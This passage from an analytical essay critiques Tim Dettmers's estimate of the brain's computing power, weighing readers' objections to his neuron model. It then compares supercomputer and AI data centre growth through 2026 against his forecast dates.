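| Concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | Sandberg and Bostrom, level 6 |
| Switching in microtubules | 10^21 or 10^28 | Tuszynski, as listed by Carlsmith and by Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Molecules, in real time | 4 × 10^29 | Markram |
| Random motion of every single molecule | 10^43 | Sandberg and Bostrom, level 10 |

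## Dettmers's estimate of at least 10^21 operations per second

Dettmers estimated the brain's computational power at 1.075 × 10^21 operations per second, about 10,000 times the highest figure from counting spikes. He calculated this without doing an experiment. He compared a neuron with a small artificial network, worked out how much arithmetic that network would take, and multiplied the result by the number of neurons and how often they fire.

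Dettmers thought the spike count was out of date. He wrote that Kurzweil's estimate rested on the neuroscience of 2005, and that if knowledge of the brain doubles every year, scientists then knew about 0.1% of what they knew in 2015. That is a poor reason to expect a higher number, because new findings can also show that a detail doesn't matter. His better reason was that dendrites, which older models treated as passive cables, process signals themselves. He wrote that this alone raises the brain's complexity by several powers of ten, and he built his model to estimate the increase.

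### A neuron as a small convolutional network

In 2015 the best programs for recognising images relied on an operation called convolution. The program slides a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies every number in the filter by the pixel underneath and adds up the results. A filter with positive numbers on the left and negative ones on the right gives a large result wherever the image has a vertical edge.

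For an image of 100 × 100 pixels and a filter of 3 × 3, the program does 9 multiplications at each of about 10,000 positions, or 90,000 in all. In general,

multiplications = entries in the input × entries in the filter

because each number in the filter meets each pixel in turn.

The same arithmetic describes diffusion. When several drops of ink fall into a dish of water, each drop spreads by the same rule, and the ink at any spot is the sum of what has arrived from all of them. Dettmers applied this to the charged particles that enter a neuron at its synapses and spread along its dendrites. In his model, the signals arriving at the synapses are the image, and the branches of the dendrites are the filter.

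He found counterparts for the neuron's other stages too. The strength of a synapse works like the adjustable weight on a connection in an artificial network. A dendritic spike amplifies the signals in neighbouring branches, much as "max pooling" in an image network replaces a patch of values with the largest one. The cell body turns the result into a firing rate, which can't fall below zero. A neuron that reaches its threshold sometimes fails to fire, and he likened this to dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random.

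The last stages take a weighted sum, convert it into a firing rate, and use a random process to determine when spikes occur. Neuroscientists call a model with these stages a linear-nonlinear-Poisson model. Dettmers used an extended version that includes the dendrites. He said other good models were available, and he chose this one mainly because it is close to deep learning. That similarity makes it convenient for comparing brains with AI programs, but another model might compute what a neuron does with fewer operations.

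Brain simulations usually model the spread of charge with differential equations instead, which state how fast each voltage is changing. They solve these equations with Euler's method, which assumes that the present rate of change holds for a very short time, calculates the new voltage, and repeats. Dettmers granted that this method is computationally very efficient and accurate enough to reproduce the activity of real neurons. He rejected it because programmers generally can't train such a simulation, so it can't form anything like a memory. A convolutional network can learn through backpropagation, the standard training method, which calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce the network's errors.

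This reason is weak. Recurrent networks carry a stored state from one moment to the next, much as Euler's method does, and programmers were already training them by backpropagation in 2015. The compact neuron model by Spieler and colleagues, with its slowly fading memories, is a more recent example. And if a method that takes little computation already reproduces what neurons do, the larger amount that another method takes can't be the minimum a computer needs.

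### The numbers that go in

Most of the derivation concerns two kinds of cell in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that holds about three-quarters of the brain's neurons. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which are tiny, and about 100 million Purkinje cells, which are among the largest neurons in the brain. Each Purkinje cell receives signals from granule cells at roughly 100,000 synapses.

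Dettmers assumed that a granule cell has 4 dendrites with 3 branches each and that a Purkinje cell has 1,000 dendrites with 10 branches each. He then added a dimension for time, because charge lingers in a neuron before the cell pumps it out.

He based the length of this dimension on the psychological finding that people need about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object consciously and reliably. At the 30 frames per second of ordinary video, that is 2.4 to 6 frames, and he settled on 5 time steps. The filter for a granule cell therefore has 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 entries, and the filter for a Purkinje cell has 10 × 1,000 × 5 = 50,000.

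The inputs also have a time dimension, so a Purkinje cell's 100,000 synapses over 5 time steps make 500,000 inputs. By the rule for convolution, one update of the cell takes 500,000 × 50,000 = 2.5 × 10^10 multiplications. Dettmers assumes that each cell fires 200 times per second and updates once per spike, so the 100 million Purkinje cells need 5 × 10^20 operations per second, or 10^21 if each multiplication and the addition that follows it count separately. All the granule cells, with 15 inputs each, need only about 4.5 × 10^16.

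This comes close to the published total, but a sum that Takayuki Muranushi, a reader, wrote out in the comments under the essay matches it exactly. Byrnes later treated it as the essay's main calculation. In this sum, each of the brain's 86 billion neurons has 10,000 synapses and 50 dendrites with 5 branches each.

| | Average neuron, whole brain | Purkinje cells alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 8.6 × 10^10 | 10^8 |
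| Inputs (synapses × time steps) | 10,000 × 5 | 100,000 × 5 |
| Filter (branches × dendrites × time steps) | 5 × 50 × 5 | 10 × 1,000 × 5 |
| Updates per second | 200 | 200 |
| Operations per second | 1.075 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^20 (10^21 with additions) |
| Operations for each spike that reaches a synapse | 6,250 | 250,000 (500,000 with additions) |

The estimate is so high because Dettmers's model uses thousands of operations for each spike that reaches a synapse, or hundreds of thousands if the Purkinje cells account for the total, whereas Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100 (last row).

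Some of the inputs are inconsistent. The essay gives the adult brain about 300 billion dendrites, which is 3.5 per neuron rather than 50. Using 3.5 lowers the whole-brain sum to 7.5 × 10^19. An average can mislead, though, because the model multiplies synapses by dendrites, and Purkinje cells have very many of both.

The time steps are also inconsistent. Five video frames last 167 milliseconds, so each step lasts 33 milliseconds, but the model updates every neuron 200 times per second, or once every 5 milliseconds. At one update per frame, the total would be 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second. Keeping the 5-millisecond updates and still covering 167 milliseconds would take about 33 steps instead of 5, which would raise the total about 44-fold. The biological evidence doesn't show which is right. The 80 to 200 milliseconds is the time a whole visual system takes to recognise something, and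 charge may linger in a single neuron for a much shorter time. Dettmers wrote that no single estimate of this window makes biological sense.

### Synapses multiplied by branches

The most important objection is to multiplying synapses by branches. In the comments, a reader named Herbert asked why the computation for a Purkinje cell should be the number of inputs times the number of branches, as if a program had to work out the spread of charge through all 10,000 branches separately for each of 100,000 synapses. A program could combine the inputs first and then work out the spread once. The 100,000 synapses would then account for most of the computation, and the total would be close to Kurzweil's estimate.

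Dettmers answered that a convolution requires this much computation. Herbert replied that a synapse stays in one place on one branch and directly affects the voltage only there. The rule for how charge spreads doesn't depend on the number of synapses, so a program needs only a list of which branches connect to which. Dettmers conceded that this was "problematic in my model". He said he couldn't treat diffusion as the continuous process it is and still compare the brain with deep learning on digital computers. He called the result ugly but a fair approximation.

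Byrnes made the same objection in 2021 and said he had taken parts of it from these comments. He said the multiplication implies a separate calculation for every pair of a synapse and a branch, which are usually on different dendrites. He thought a program could instead work in stages and calculate how dendrite 2 affects dendrite 6 using only a summary of the activity on dendrite 2, such as whether it is spiking, without considering each of its synapses.

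Multiplying the average neuron's 10,000 synapses by its 250 branches gives 2.5 million pairs. A program that works in stages handles each synapse once and each branch once, which takes 10,250 steps, or 244 times fewer. Even if every branch affected every other branch directly, that would add only 62,500 steps, and the total would still be 34 times lower than 2.5 million.

Another reader, Rick, noticed a related problem. An image network slides one filter over the whole picture, whereas the visual cortex has many neurons that look for the same kind of edge, each applying its filter to a different part of the scene. Dettmers agreed that a neuron is best seen as a single filter and said this would change his estimate, though he thought his overall point still stood. The change is large, because a filter that stays in one place needs only about one multiplication per input, which removes most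 of the extra factor.

Muranushi objected to how Dettmers counted the operations in the convolution. Dettmers had justified his combined filters by saying that a convolution over two dimensions equals one over the first followed by one over the second. Muranushi pointed out that, if so, a program can store the result of the first and then do the second, so a 3 × 4 filter takes 3 + 4 = 7 operations per input instead of 12. Separating the time dimension in this way, he got 4.4 × 10^19 operations per second for the whole brain, about 24 times less, even though he still multiplied synapses by branches. Daniel Smith added that the shortcut works only for filters that split into one-dimensional parts. Dettmers promised to update the mathematics. But his reason for combining the dimensions holds only if his filters split, and in that case he has overcounted.

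The estimate multiplies by 5 time steps for the synapses and another 5 for the branches, and Byrnes objected to this factor of 25 too. Suppose the charge in a dendrite falls by a fifth in each step. A program can store the present charge, multiply it by 0.8, and add whatever has just arrived. These two operations cover all the earlier inputs, because their effect is already in the stored number. This reduces the factor of 25 to about 1, although Byrnes granted that 25 is small compared with the other differences.

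He also reduced the count by roughly another factor of ten, because most synapses have received no spike for hundreds of milliseconds and a program can skip them. Altogether, he thought the count was about 50,000 times too high, which would bring it down to 2 × 10^16. He asked readers not to treat that as his own estimate, because he had only argued against one number and had never simulated a neuron. He deferred to Carlsmith for a positive estimate.

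### How often neurons fire

Dettmers's calculation uses an average of 200 spikes per second for every neuron, a figure he said Kurzweil's method also uses. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that most neurons receive inputs and fire 50 to 1,000 times per second. In 2015 a commenter on LessWrong dismissed the essay partly because, the commenter said, neurons fire less than once per second on average. Lennie's energy calculation supports this objection and rules out an average of 200 for the cortex.

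Witali Dunin-Barkowski, another reader of the essay, made a similar point about granule cells. He wrote that they can reach 500 spikes per second, but only very rarely, and average around 10. He counted about 505 incoming and outgoing synapses per cell and multiplied by 10 spikes per second to get roughly 5,000 operations per second. Dettmers's total, divided among the roughly 10^11 granule cells that Dunin-Barkowski assumed, came to 10^10 operations per second for each cell. Dettmers replied that these were "indeed some errors that I made" and said he would fix them.

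Dettmers told Herbert that dendrites process information even when they produce no spikes. If so, a program must keep updating them, and the 200 is better read as a number of updates per second. That rate is low, since many simulations use 1,000. But this justifies the 200 only for the work on the dendritic branches. The model also counts all 10,000 synapses at every update, even though a synapse at which no spike has arrived has nothing new to contribute.

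The table shows how the total changes with the firing rate and the number of operations per spike at a synapse. It keeps the whole-brain sum's figure of 8.6 × 10^14 synapses, which is near the top of the usual range.

| Spikes per second | 1 operation | 100 operations | 6,250 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.7 × 10^17 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| 10 | 8.6 × 10^15 | 8.6 × 10^17 | 5.4 × 10^19 |
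| 1 | 8.6 × 10^14 | 8.6 × 10^16 | 5.4 × 10^18 |
| 0.1 | 8.6 × 10^13 | 8.6 × 10^15 | 5.4 × 10^17 |

The estimate reaches 10^21 only with both the high firing rate and the thousands of operations for each spike. With one spike per second, it falls to about 5 × 10^18, even if everything else in the model is right. With 100 operations for each spike as well, it falls to about 9 × 10^16, which is within Carlsmith's range.

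Dettmers's total is close to the 2 × 10^21 that Carlsmith scaled up from the seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues. Per neuron, Dettmers estimates 1.25 × 10^10 operations per second, and the network uses 2 × 10^10. This agreement is weak support for Dettmers's estimate. The network does about 10 million multiplications 1,000 times per second, while Dettmers's model does 62.5 million multiplications 200 times per second, so the totals are close only because these differences roughly cancel. Smaller networks have also since imitated the same simulated cell.

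### The weight of the cerebellum

According to the essay, the cerebellum carries out almost all of the brain's computation, while the cerebrum, the large upper part, carries out almost all of its important functions. The claim is more extreme in the Purkinje version of the sum, where about 0.1% of the brain's neurons would do nearly all the computation.

The LessWrong commenter called it ridiculous to attribute more computing power to the cerebellum than to the cortex, because the cortex has more synapses and more volume and the brain is reasonably efficient. Animals need extra food to sustain brain tissue, so evolution is unlikely to have kept so much cortex if much less tissue could do nearly all the computing.

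By Dettmers's own figures, the Purkinje cells have 10^13 synapses in total and the cerebrum has 1 to 3 × 10^14. The Purkinje cells therefore have less than a tenth of the synapses, but they account for almost all of the computation in his estimate. This is only because his model multiplies synapses by branches, which favours cells with many of both. If a program adds the two instead, the work is roughly proportional to the number of synapses, and most of it is for the cerebrum.

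The estimate would still be high without the cerebellum. If each of the cerebrum's 21.5 billion neurons requires the average neuron's 1.25 × 10^10 operations per second, the cerebrum alone requires 2.7 × 10^20, about half as much as the Purkinje cells. Removing the cerebellum but keeping the rest of the method therefore lowers the estimate by less than a factor of ten.

Whether to count the cerebellum matters more if the goal is a machine with human abilities than if it is to emulate a whole brain. One reader, Jayeson Lee-Steere, wrote that people don't need a cerebellum, or even both halves of the cortex, to count as having human-level intelligence. Dettmers had argued in the essay that the cerebellum is crucial for abstract thinking. As evidence, he said that changes in its front part between the ages of 23 and 25 can shift non-verbal IQ by up to 30 points. The paper on such changes in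 his reference list is about teenagers. Even if the link is real, it would show that the cerebellum affects intelligence, not that the brain needs 10^20 operations per second there.

### Why Dettmers calls it a lower bound

Dettmers called his figure a lower bound because his model leaves out many features of the brain, a dozen of which he listed. Some are electrical: signals that travel back from the cell body into the dendrites, processing in the endings that release chemicals and in the tiny spines on which synapses sit, the exact shape of the dendrites, and direct electrical contacts between neurons. Others are chemical, such as vesicles that carry several neurotransmitters at once and the many ways in which signals switch proteins and genes on and off. He also listed glial cells. His estimate includes no operations for learning, because nobody knows how the brain learns.

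He left these out because they were too complicated or too specialised, or because there was too little evidence to model them mathematically. He estimated the effect of only one group, the backward-travelling signals, which he thought might almost double the total. The omissions are therefore a reason to expect a higher total than the model's, but we can't tell from the list how much higher. If the corrected count is nearer 10^17, the omitted processes would have to increase it ten-thousandfold to reach 10^21.

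Readers also challenged one of the biological claims behind the essay's list, that neurons alter their genome from day to day to suit the task. John Smith objected that the cells use chemical marks on the DNA to change which genes are active, without changing the DNA sequence. When someone else asked for a source, Dettmers pointed to a paper and said that it dealt more with such marks than with direct changes to the genome. Either process could affect how a neuron behaves, but over minutes or hours, and a program can simulate such slow changes with few operations per second.

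Byrnes gave a more general answer to the omissions. He had argued in an earlier post that building brain-inspired AI is far easier than understanding the brain, so an engineer could leave out much of this detail. He described the disagreement as a clash of intuitions and did not claim to have a rigorous proof.

Even if the model leaves things out, the figure is a lower bound only if the operations it does include are unavoidable. Lee-Steere told Dettmers that the bound assumes every operation is essential, all the time, and that no other method can give the same result. A reader named Anton illustrated the problem with transistors, the tiny switches in computer chips. Physicists have models of how current flows through a transistor that take a great deal of computation to run. Multiplying the operations needed for such a model by the number of transistors in a processor makes the processor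 appear to compute vastly more than it does. Mark Gubrud made the same comparison with whole computers, writing that this method would make an ordinary machine seem many powers of ten faster than its measured speed.

Dettmers told Anton that this was a good point and "quite right". He added a similar point, that programmers can remove 90% of the numbers in a trained network without losing any of its abilities. He still thought a computationally rich model was reasonable, because both brains and networks may have to do a lot of useless processing to find the useful part. That may be true of how a brain learns, but it doesn't establish how many operations per second are unavoidable, which a lower bound has to do. He agreed with Gubrud on some points and disagreed on others, without saying which.

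Takuya Matsuda wrote in the comments that a Japanese team had simulated a cat's cerebellum of a billion neurons in real time in 2016, on a supercomputer with 2 petaFLOP/s. That is at most 2 million FLOP/s per neuron, about 6,000 times less than in Dettmers's model. At that rate, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would need about 1.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Dettmers replied that such models are too simplistic and reveal little about what the brain is doing. I think his objection is fair, since running in real time doesn't show that a simulation does a cerebellum's job, but nobody has shown that his model, which needs far more computation, would do it either.

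Asked about criticism on Reddit, Dettmers said he planned to update the essay to address its shortcomings but had little time. The essay still gives 1.075 × 10^21. In a November 2017 comment under *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, he used the term "lower bound" for the time until AGI, which he expected to take at least a century, rather than for this figure. Around 2020 he wrote on LessWrong that he stood by the essay. In December 2025 Byrnes added a note to his own post withdrawing many details of its opening section, on how expensive brain-like programs are to run, but said he was more confident than ever in his criticism of the 10^21.

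## From the estimate to a date, and how computers have grown since 2015

Converting the 21 doublings that Dettmers counted between Tianhe-2 and the brain into a date requires knowing how long each doubling takes. If matching the brain takes less computing power than he estimated, all his dates are too late. But how fast computers grow doesn't depend on the brain, and we can now test that half of the projection against eleven years of new machines.

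### 2037, 2053 or 2078

Dettmers gave a date for each of three growth rates:

| Growth rate, as he describes it | Date | Years per doubling that the date implies |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 2037 | 1.05 |
| Average of the last 60 years | 2053 | 1.8 |
| Slower growth, held back by networks and other problems | 2078 | 3 |

The first row is wrongly labeled as Moore's law, which usually means that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months. At that rate, 21 doublings starting in 2015 would finish between 2046 and 2057. To finish by 2037, computers would have to double in speed about every twelve and a half months.

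Supercomputers did grow that fast. The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by their speed on the LINPACK test. The leader of the first list, in June 1993, ran at 6 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Tianhe-2 took the lead in June 2013 with 3.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 19 doublings in 20 years. Builders outpaced Moore's law because they bought more chips as well as better ones. So 2037 is a fair date if supercomputers kept growing as they did until 2013. Dettmers doubted that they would, because growth had already begun to slow.

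He preferred three years per doubling, the rate at which he said computer network bandwidth was growing. He expected networks to become the limiting factor, and wrote that the 2078 estimate "might be quite accurate".

He moved the date from 2078 to "beyond 2100" because his lower bound left out some processes and because AI programs are slow, but he did not estimate the size of either effect. At three years per doubling, the extra 22 years amount to about seven more doublings, so the gap between brain and computer would have to be some 160 times wider than he calculated. That would happen, for example, if the brain needed 16 times more computation than his lower bound and AI programs ran at a tenth of the test speed. Either is possible, but the date after 2100 is his judgement and does not follow from the calculation.

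### LINPACK and HPCG

Dettmers started from Tianhe-2's score of 0.58 × 10^15 on the High Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG), a stricter test than LINPACK. He chose it because he thought LINPACK scores had little to do with the speed of practical programs. Tianhe-2's LINPACK score was 58 times higher, and starting from it would have removed almost six doublings and brought the slow date forward from 2078 to about 2060.

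LINPACK solves a very large system of equations. Nearly all the work is multiplying dense matrices, which are grids of numbers with few or no zeros. Multiplying two grids of 1,000 × 1,000 numbers takes a billion multiplications but only two million inputs, so the chip uses each input 1,000 times. Because the chip can fetch a number from memory once and reuse it many times, slow memory hardly delays the calculation.

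HPCG solves equations like those that describe how heat spreads through a solid. Each point directly affects only its neighbours, so most of the coefficients in the equations are zero, and the chip skips them. It fetches each of the others from memory and uses it only about once, so a machine's HPCG score depends mainly on how quickly its memory and network deliver data.

China's LineShine, now first on both LINPACK and HPCG, has a theoretical peak of 2.736 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It reaches about 80% of this peak on LINPACK (TOP500, 2026) but 0.8% on HPCG.

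Dettmers thought even HPCG overstated how well supercomputers would run AI programs. When many computers train one neural network, each uses part of the data to calculate changes to the network's weights, and they must keep exchanging these changes. In 2015 this exchange could take longer than the arithmetic. He wrote that a deep learning program would run slower on some TOP500 machines than on a desktop computer.

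That has not held for the machines that companies now build for AI. Training a large model is mostly multiplying dense matrices, as in LINPACK, and engineers have learned to exchange data while the arithmetic continues. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, they ran at roughly 40% of their peak rate, which is much closer to a LINPACK result than to an HPCG result.

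Although HPCG is too harsh a benchmark for predicting AI, it may still be the better guide to when a computer could simulate a brain. When a spike arrives, the simulation has to fetch the strength of one synapse, use it once, and move on to a synapse elsewhere in memory. HPCG uses memory in a similar way.

### Supercomputers since 2015

TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) gives LineShine 22.0 petaFLOP/s on HPCG and 2,198 on LINPACK. The November 2026 list has the same leader with the same scores. Since July 2015, the best results have grown as follows:

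| | July 2015 | November 2026 | Growth | Years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPCG | 0.58 petaFLOP/s | 22.0 petaFLOP/s | 38 times | 2.2 |
| LINPACK | 33.9 petaFLOP/s | 2,198 petaFLOP/s | 65 times | 1.9 |

If the HPCG record had followed the path to 2037, it would now be about 1,000 petaFLOP/s. On the path to 2053 it would be about 46, and on the path to 2078 about 8. The actual record, 22 petaFLOP/s, lies between the two slower paths. At the average pace since 2015, it would reach Dettmers's figure of 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s in about 2060. So far, he was right to reject 2037 and a little too pessimistic in preferring 2078. He was also right that data would move less quickly than chips could calculate, since HPCG performance has grown more slowly than LINPACK performance. His references include an interview entitled "Why there will be no exascale computing before 2020". The first machine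 to reach 10^18 FLOP/s on LINPACK, Frontier in the United States, did so in 2022.

Almost all of the growth came in the first five years, as Japan's Fugaku had already reached 16.0 petaFLOP/s on HPCG by November 2020. In the six years since then, the record has risen by only 37%, which is about 13 years per doubling. This slow pace supports the sceptics more strongly than any other figure on the growth of computers. If it continued, the HPCG record would reach 10^18 FLOP/s only in about 2099, and 10^21 not until the twenty-third century.

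Fugaku is part of the reason, because its designers gave it unusually fast memory. It reaches 3.6% of its LINPACK speed on HPCG, compared with 1% for LineShine and for El Capitan, the American machine that led before LineShine. The HPCG record has grown faster recently. TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) lists El Capitan first with 17.4 petaFLOP/s in November 2025, and the rise to 22.0 a year later is close to Dettmers's rate of one doubling every three years, although a single new machine accounts for all of it.

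The other explanation is that buyers have moved elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* reports that the November 2026 list has only 27 new machines, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993. The combined LINPACK speed of all 500 rose by 4.4% in six months. At that rate, it would take eight years to double. TOP500 said in a statement, quoted in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*, that growth "has indeed shifted toward AI factories". If that is right, the list's slow growth reflects how much governments and universities spend on supercomputers more than what engineers can build.

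### AI data centres

The largest AI data centres mostly don't appear in the TOP500, so outsiders have to estimate their speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows the growth of AI, does this from satellite images, building permits and company statements. It gives its estimates in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. An H100 can perform about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

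A 16-bit number holds about three significant digits. LINPACK and HPCG use 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 digits but take chips much longer to process. Dettmers didn't say what precision his estimate required, but he derived it by comparing the brain with deep learning, which works well with 16 bits, so the lower precision is a fair basis for comparison.

Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* lists the largest sites by Epoch's estimates. First is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Its peak is therefore about

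1.1 × 10^6 × 0.99 × 10^15 ≈ 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

This is almost exactly the figure that Dettmers gave for the brain, and it comes 11 years before the earliest of his three dates.

Counting the chips gives a similar answer. Heffernan's *SpaceX* quotes Musk as saying on 25 September 2026 that the site had 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips, both from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Each has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so together they could reach 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Musk's figures need some caution, because when he spoke of starting up a gigawatt of capacity at Colossus 2, satellite images showed enough cooling for only 350 megawatts, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*.

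Electricity use allows another check. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing hardware at Colossus 2 can draw about 946 megawatts. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so this is enough power for about 490,000 chips, with a combined peak of 1.2 × 10^21. The check isn't fully independent, because Epoch sometimes works out a site's power from its chips. Epoch expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the same margin applies to speed, the peak could be from 0.8 to 1.5 × 10^21. It is safe to say that the largest site has reached about 10^21, but not that it has passed 1.075 × 10^21.

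Electrical power alone is a poor guide to which site is fastest. Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, can draw 1,037 megawatts, more than Colossus 2, but Kiplinger puts its computing power at only 818,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, is closer to Colossus 2 in computing power. ITPro puts the two together at 2.12 million H100-equivalents, which leaves about a million for Abilene.

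These sites have grown much faster than the supercomputers on the TOP500 list. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* summarises a 2025 study by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, which found a similar pace over a longer period. The 16-bit performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Roughly half of the growth (on a logarithmic scale) therefore came from buying more chips, and that half can continue only while someone pays for the chips and supplies the power.

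Owners plan to go well past 10^21 FLOP/s. ServerNews reports that Musk expects Colossus 2 to have about 1.2 million Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, which would bring its peak to about 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, for that site at the end of 2028. Such projections often slip. Epoch once expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

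### What the AI sites could sustain

Computers sustain less than their peak rate in practice. At the 40% of peak that Meta achieved, all of Colossus 2 would sustain about 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which would have to double a little more than once to reach Dettmers's figure. At the recent pace of growth, the largest site would get there in about a year. This assumes that the whole site works on one program, but Epoch warns that a data centre can run many jobs at once or be split among users. SpaceXAI already rents some of the chips at Colossus 2 to another company.

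The AI sites look much slower on HPCG. Colossus 2 has no published score, but its speed can be roughly guessed from a smaller machine with similar chips. SoftBank's CHIE-4 in Japan, which has about 4,000 Blackwell chips judging by its core count, reaches 3.76 petaFLOP/s, or about 0.9 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip. At that rate, half a million chips would reach about 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That is an upper limit, because larger machines usually lose more speed in linking their chips together.

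Even so, this would be some 20 times LineShine's score and about 2,300 times short of Dettmers's estimate, a gap of about 11 doublings. If the peak speed of AI sites keeps doubling every nine months, and their HPCG speed keeps up, they would close the gap in about 2035. If each doubling takes three years, they would close it in about 2060. Counting AI data centres as computers therefore gives a much earlier date on Dettmers's own benchmark than the TOP500 suggests.

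### Whether networks and memory set the pace

Dettmers's three-year doubling time depended on network speed. In 2015 the newest switches and cables carried 100 gigabits per second, and he expected a long wait for the next advance. Heffernan reports that a new building beside Colossus 2 is to use 800-gigabit network cards. Going from 100 to 800 gigabits took three doublings in 11 years, or nearly four years each, so individual connections improved even more slowly than Dettmers assumed.

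He wrongly expected whole machines to improve at the same rate. Builders can give each chip its own network connection and link dozens of chips inside one rack with much faster wiring. Programmers can also divide a model so that most of the traffic stays within the rack. Networks remain a constraint, but they haven't limited the growth of AI sites to one doubling every three years.

Memory is harder to judge, because a site may have enough of it for one kind of work and too little for another. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares growth in the peak 8-bit speed of AI chips with growth in their capacity for inference (running a trained model). According to an article on the Russian site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the calculation estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each involves 262,000 tokens (words or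 pieces of words) already in memory and about 1,000 new ones. The result depends on the size and speed of the memory and the links between chips, as well as on arithmetic speed.

From the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, this capacity grew 4.6-fold across all AI chips sold to date, while peak speed grew 2.6-fold. Dettmers expected memory and networks to fall further behind, which would have made capacity grow more slowly than peak speed. But these capacities are calculated, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the calculated rate. Much of the rise also came from the switch to Blackwell chips. By the same calculation, a GB300 is eight times as capable as the older H200, but the next generation is only about 2.2 times as capable as a GB300.

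### When each requirement is met

The table gives the year in which the fastest known machine reaches each requirement. If that year is in the future, the table gives two dates. The earlier date assumes that performance on HPCG and LINPACK keeps growing at its average rate since 2015, and that the computing power of AI sites keeps doubling every nine months. The later date assumes a doubling every three years from now on, which is Dettmers's figure.

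| Requirement (FLOP/s) | HPCG | LINPACK | Peak 16-bit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 2018 | 2008 | 2008 or earlier |
| 10^18 | 2039 to 2043 | 2022 | 2018 |
| 10^21 | 2060 to 2073 | 2043 to 2053 | About 2026 |
| 10^25 | 2089 to 2113 | 2068 to 2093 | 2037 to 2066 |

Both 2018 entries are for the American supercomputer Summit, which had an HPCG score of 2.9 × 10^15 and a 16-bit peak above 3 × 10^18. The HPCG and LINPACK columns cover only machines on the TOP500 list, so they leave out the scores that the AI sites might achieve.

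The sceptics' case is strongest when computers are measured by HPCG and weakest when they are measured by peak 16-bit rate. For a requirement of 10^21, the choice between these two measures moves the date by at least 34 years, more than the 25 years between Dettmers's middle and late dates. LINPACK gives a date in between. The right measure depends on the purpose. The peak rate is right for *equal arithmetic speed*, which doesn't depend on what the machine computes. By that standard, the claim that computers won't match the brain before 2100 is already false at 10^15 and 10^18, and at 10^21 it is false or about to be. For an AI system, around 40% of the peak rate is more realistic, which delays the match by only about a year. Someone who wants to emulate a brain has better reason to use HPCG.

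Only the highest requirement in the table, 10^25, gives a date after 2100, and only with HPCG and slow growth. That requirement is Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a simulation that tracks small molecules. At the low end, LineShine's HPCG score of 2.2 × 10^16 is already above Dettmers's estimate as corrected by Byrnes, 2 × 10^16. On peak 16-bit speed, a single H100 roughly meets the 10^15 that Carlsmith thought was more likely than not enough for the brain's tasks.

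All the future dates assume that growth continues, and this assumption is most demanding in the AI column. The largest site would have to become about 9,000 times faster in ten years to get from 10^21 to 10^25 by 2037, and the limits of chips or the supply of electricity may prevent that.

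## Physical limits on chips, memory and networks

Dettmers doubts that computers can keep getting faster. In comments posted around 2020 under the username tim_dettmers, he listed physical limits that chips would reach "within a couple of years", while still far less powerful than the brain. If he is right, computers will never match the brain's computational power.

His argument works only if single chips stop improving and linking more of them does not make up for it.

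### Limits on a single chip

No part of a transistor can be smaller than an atom. In a silicon crystal the pattern of atoms repeats about every 0.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre), but chips are further from that scale than their marketing names suggest. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a spacing of about 48 nanometres between neighbouring transistor gates in what the industry calls a 3-nanometre process. (CMOS is the standard technology for making chips.) In the industry's roadmap, this spacing shrinks only to 38 nanometres by 2037. The size of atoms therefore leaves plenty of room for smaller transistors, but manufacturers don't expect to use much of it soon. They print circuits with light, and Dettmers pointed out that smaller patterns have more faults.

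Heat is a more immediate problem. A chip turns almost all of its electricity into heat, which has to leave through the surface. Until about 2005, engineers lowered the voltage whenever they shrank the transistors, so a square centimetre of chip used roughly the same power however many transistors it held. They can't lower the voltage much further, because at lower voltages transistors leak current when they should be off. An H100 produces 700 watts of heat on 8.1 square centimetres, or 86 watts per square centimetre, around ten times as much as a kitchen hot plate.

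Spreading the transistors out would make cooling easier, but signals would have to travel further. The H100's clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, and light travels only 16 centimetres in one tick, even in a vacuum.

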